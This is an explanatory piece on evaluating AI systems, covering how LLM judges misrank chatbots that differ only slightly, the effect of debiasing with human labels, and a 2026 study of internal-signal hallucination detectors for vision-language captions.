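Judges are most likely to misorder chatbots that differ only slightly. Lee and colleagues compared judges' rankings of six chatbots with a human ranking over 100 random splits of the data. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts matched the human order exactly in 86 splits, while Gemini 3 Flash's never did. Gemini 3 Flash's average rank correlation was 0.867, equivalent to swapping one neighbouring pair. Correcting the verdicts with a small human-labelled sample raised Gemini 3 Flash's exact matches to 37 splits, but lowered GPT-4.1's to 46 because the sample added noise.

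Testing more captions doesn't fix this kind of error. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that extra data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong", because the margin of error shrinks around a biased figure.

The assumption of equal error rates is most plausible for two versions of one model that write similar captions. Even then, a method that removes the obvious errors leaves the subtle ones, so c falls and the improvement looks larger than it is. Differences in length can also affect the error rates. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that cheap judges strongly prefer wordy answers, while the most capable ones show no such preference. A researcher can test the assumption by checking a few hundred claims from each model by hand, although rare errors would require checking more.

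### Why a study from October 2026 kept to objects

Some checkers use signals from inside the model as it writes, such as how much attention it pays to the image. In October 2026, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested seven such methods in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They cite benchmarks for attributes and relations but studied only objects in captions because this setting "provides the clearest ground-truth labels". Other researchers had designed the methods for that same setting.

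The labels came from applying CHAIR to 5,000 COCO photographs. Chen and colleagues removed "orange" from their main results because CHAIR confuses the colour with the fruit.

Clear labels were useful because the differences between methods were small. A method that used only how late an object appeared in the caption had an average AUROC of 79.7% over six models, close to the 81.3% of the best method based on a model's internal states or attention. Four of the five internal methods gave scores that closely tracked the object's position. With labels as uncertain as those for spatial relations, it would have been harder to tell whether the 1.6-point gap was meaningful.

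However, the results don't show whether these methods can detect a wrong colour or a misplaced dog. DetailVerifyBench labels both kinds of error, but outside researchers can't read Gemini 3 Pro's internal signals. HalDec-Bench would be a more practical place to start because it labels errors in captions by open models such as LLaVA-NeXT.
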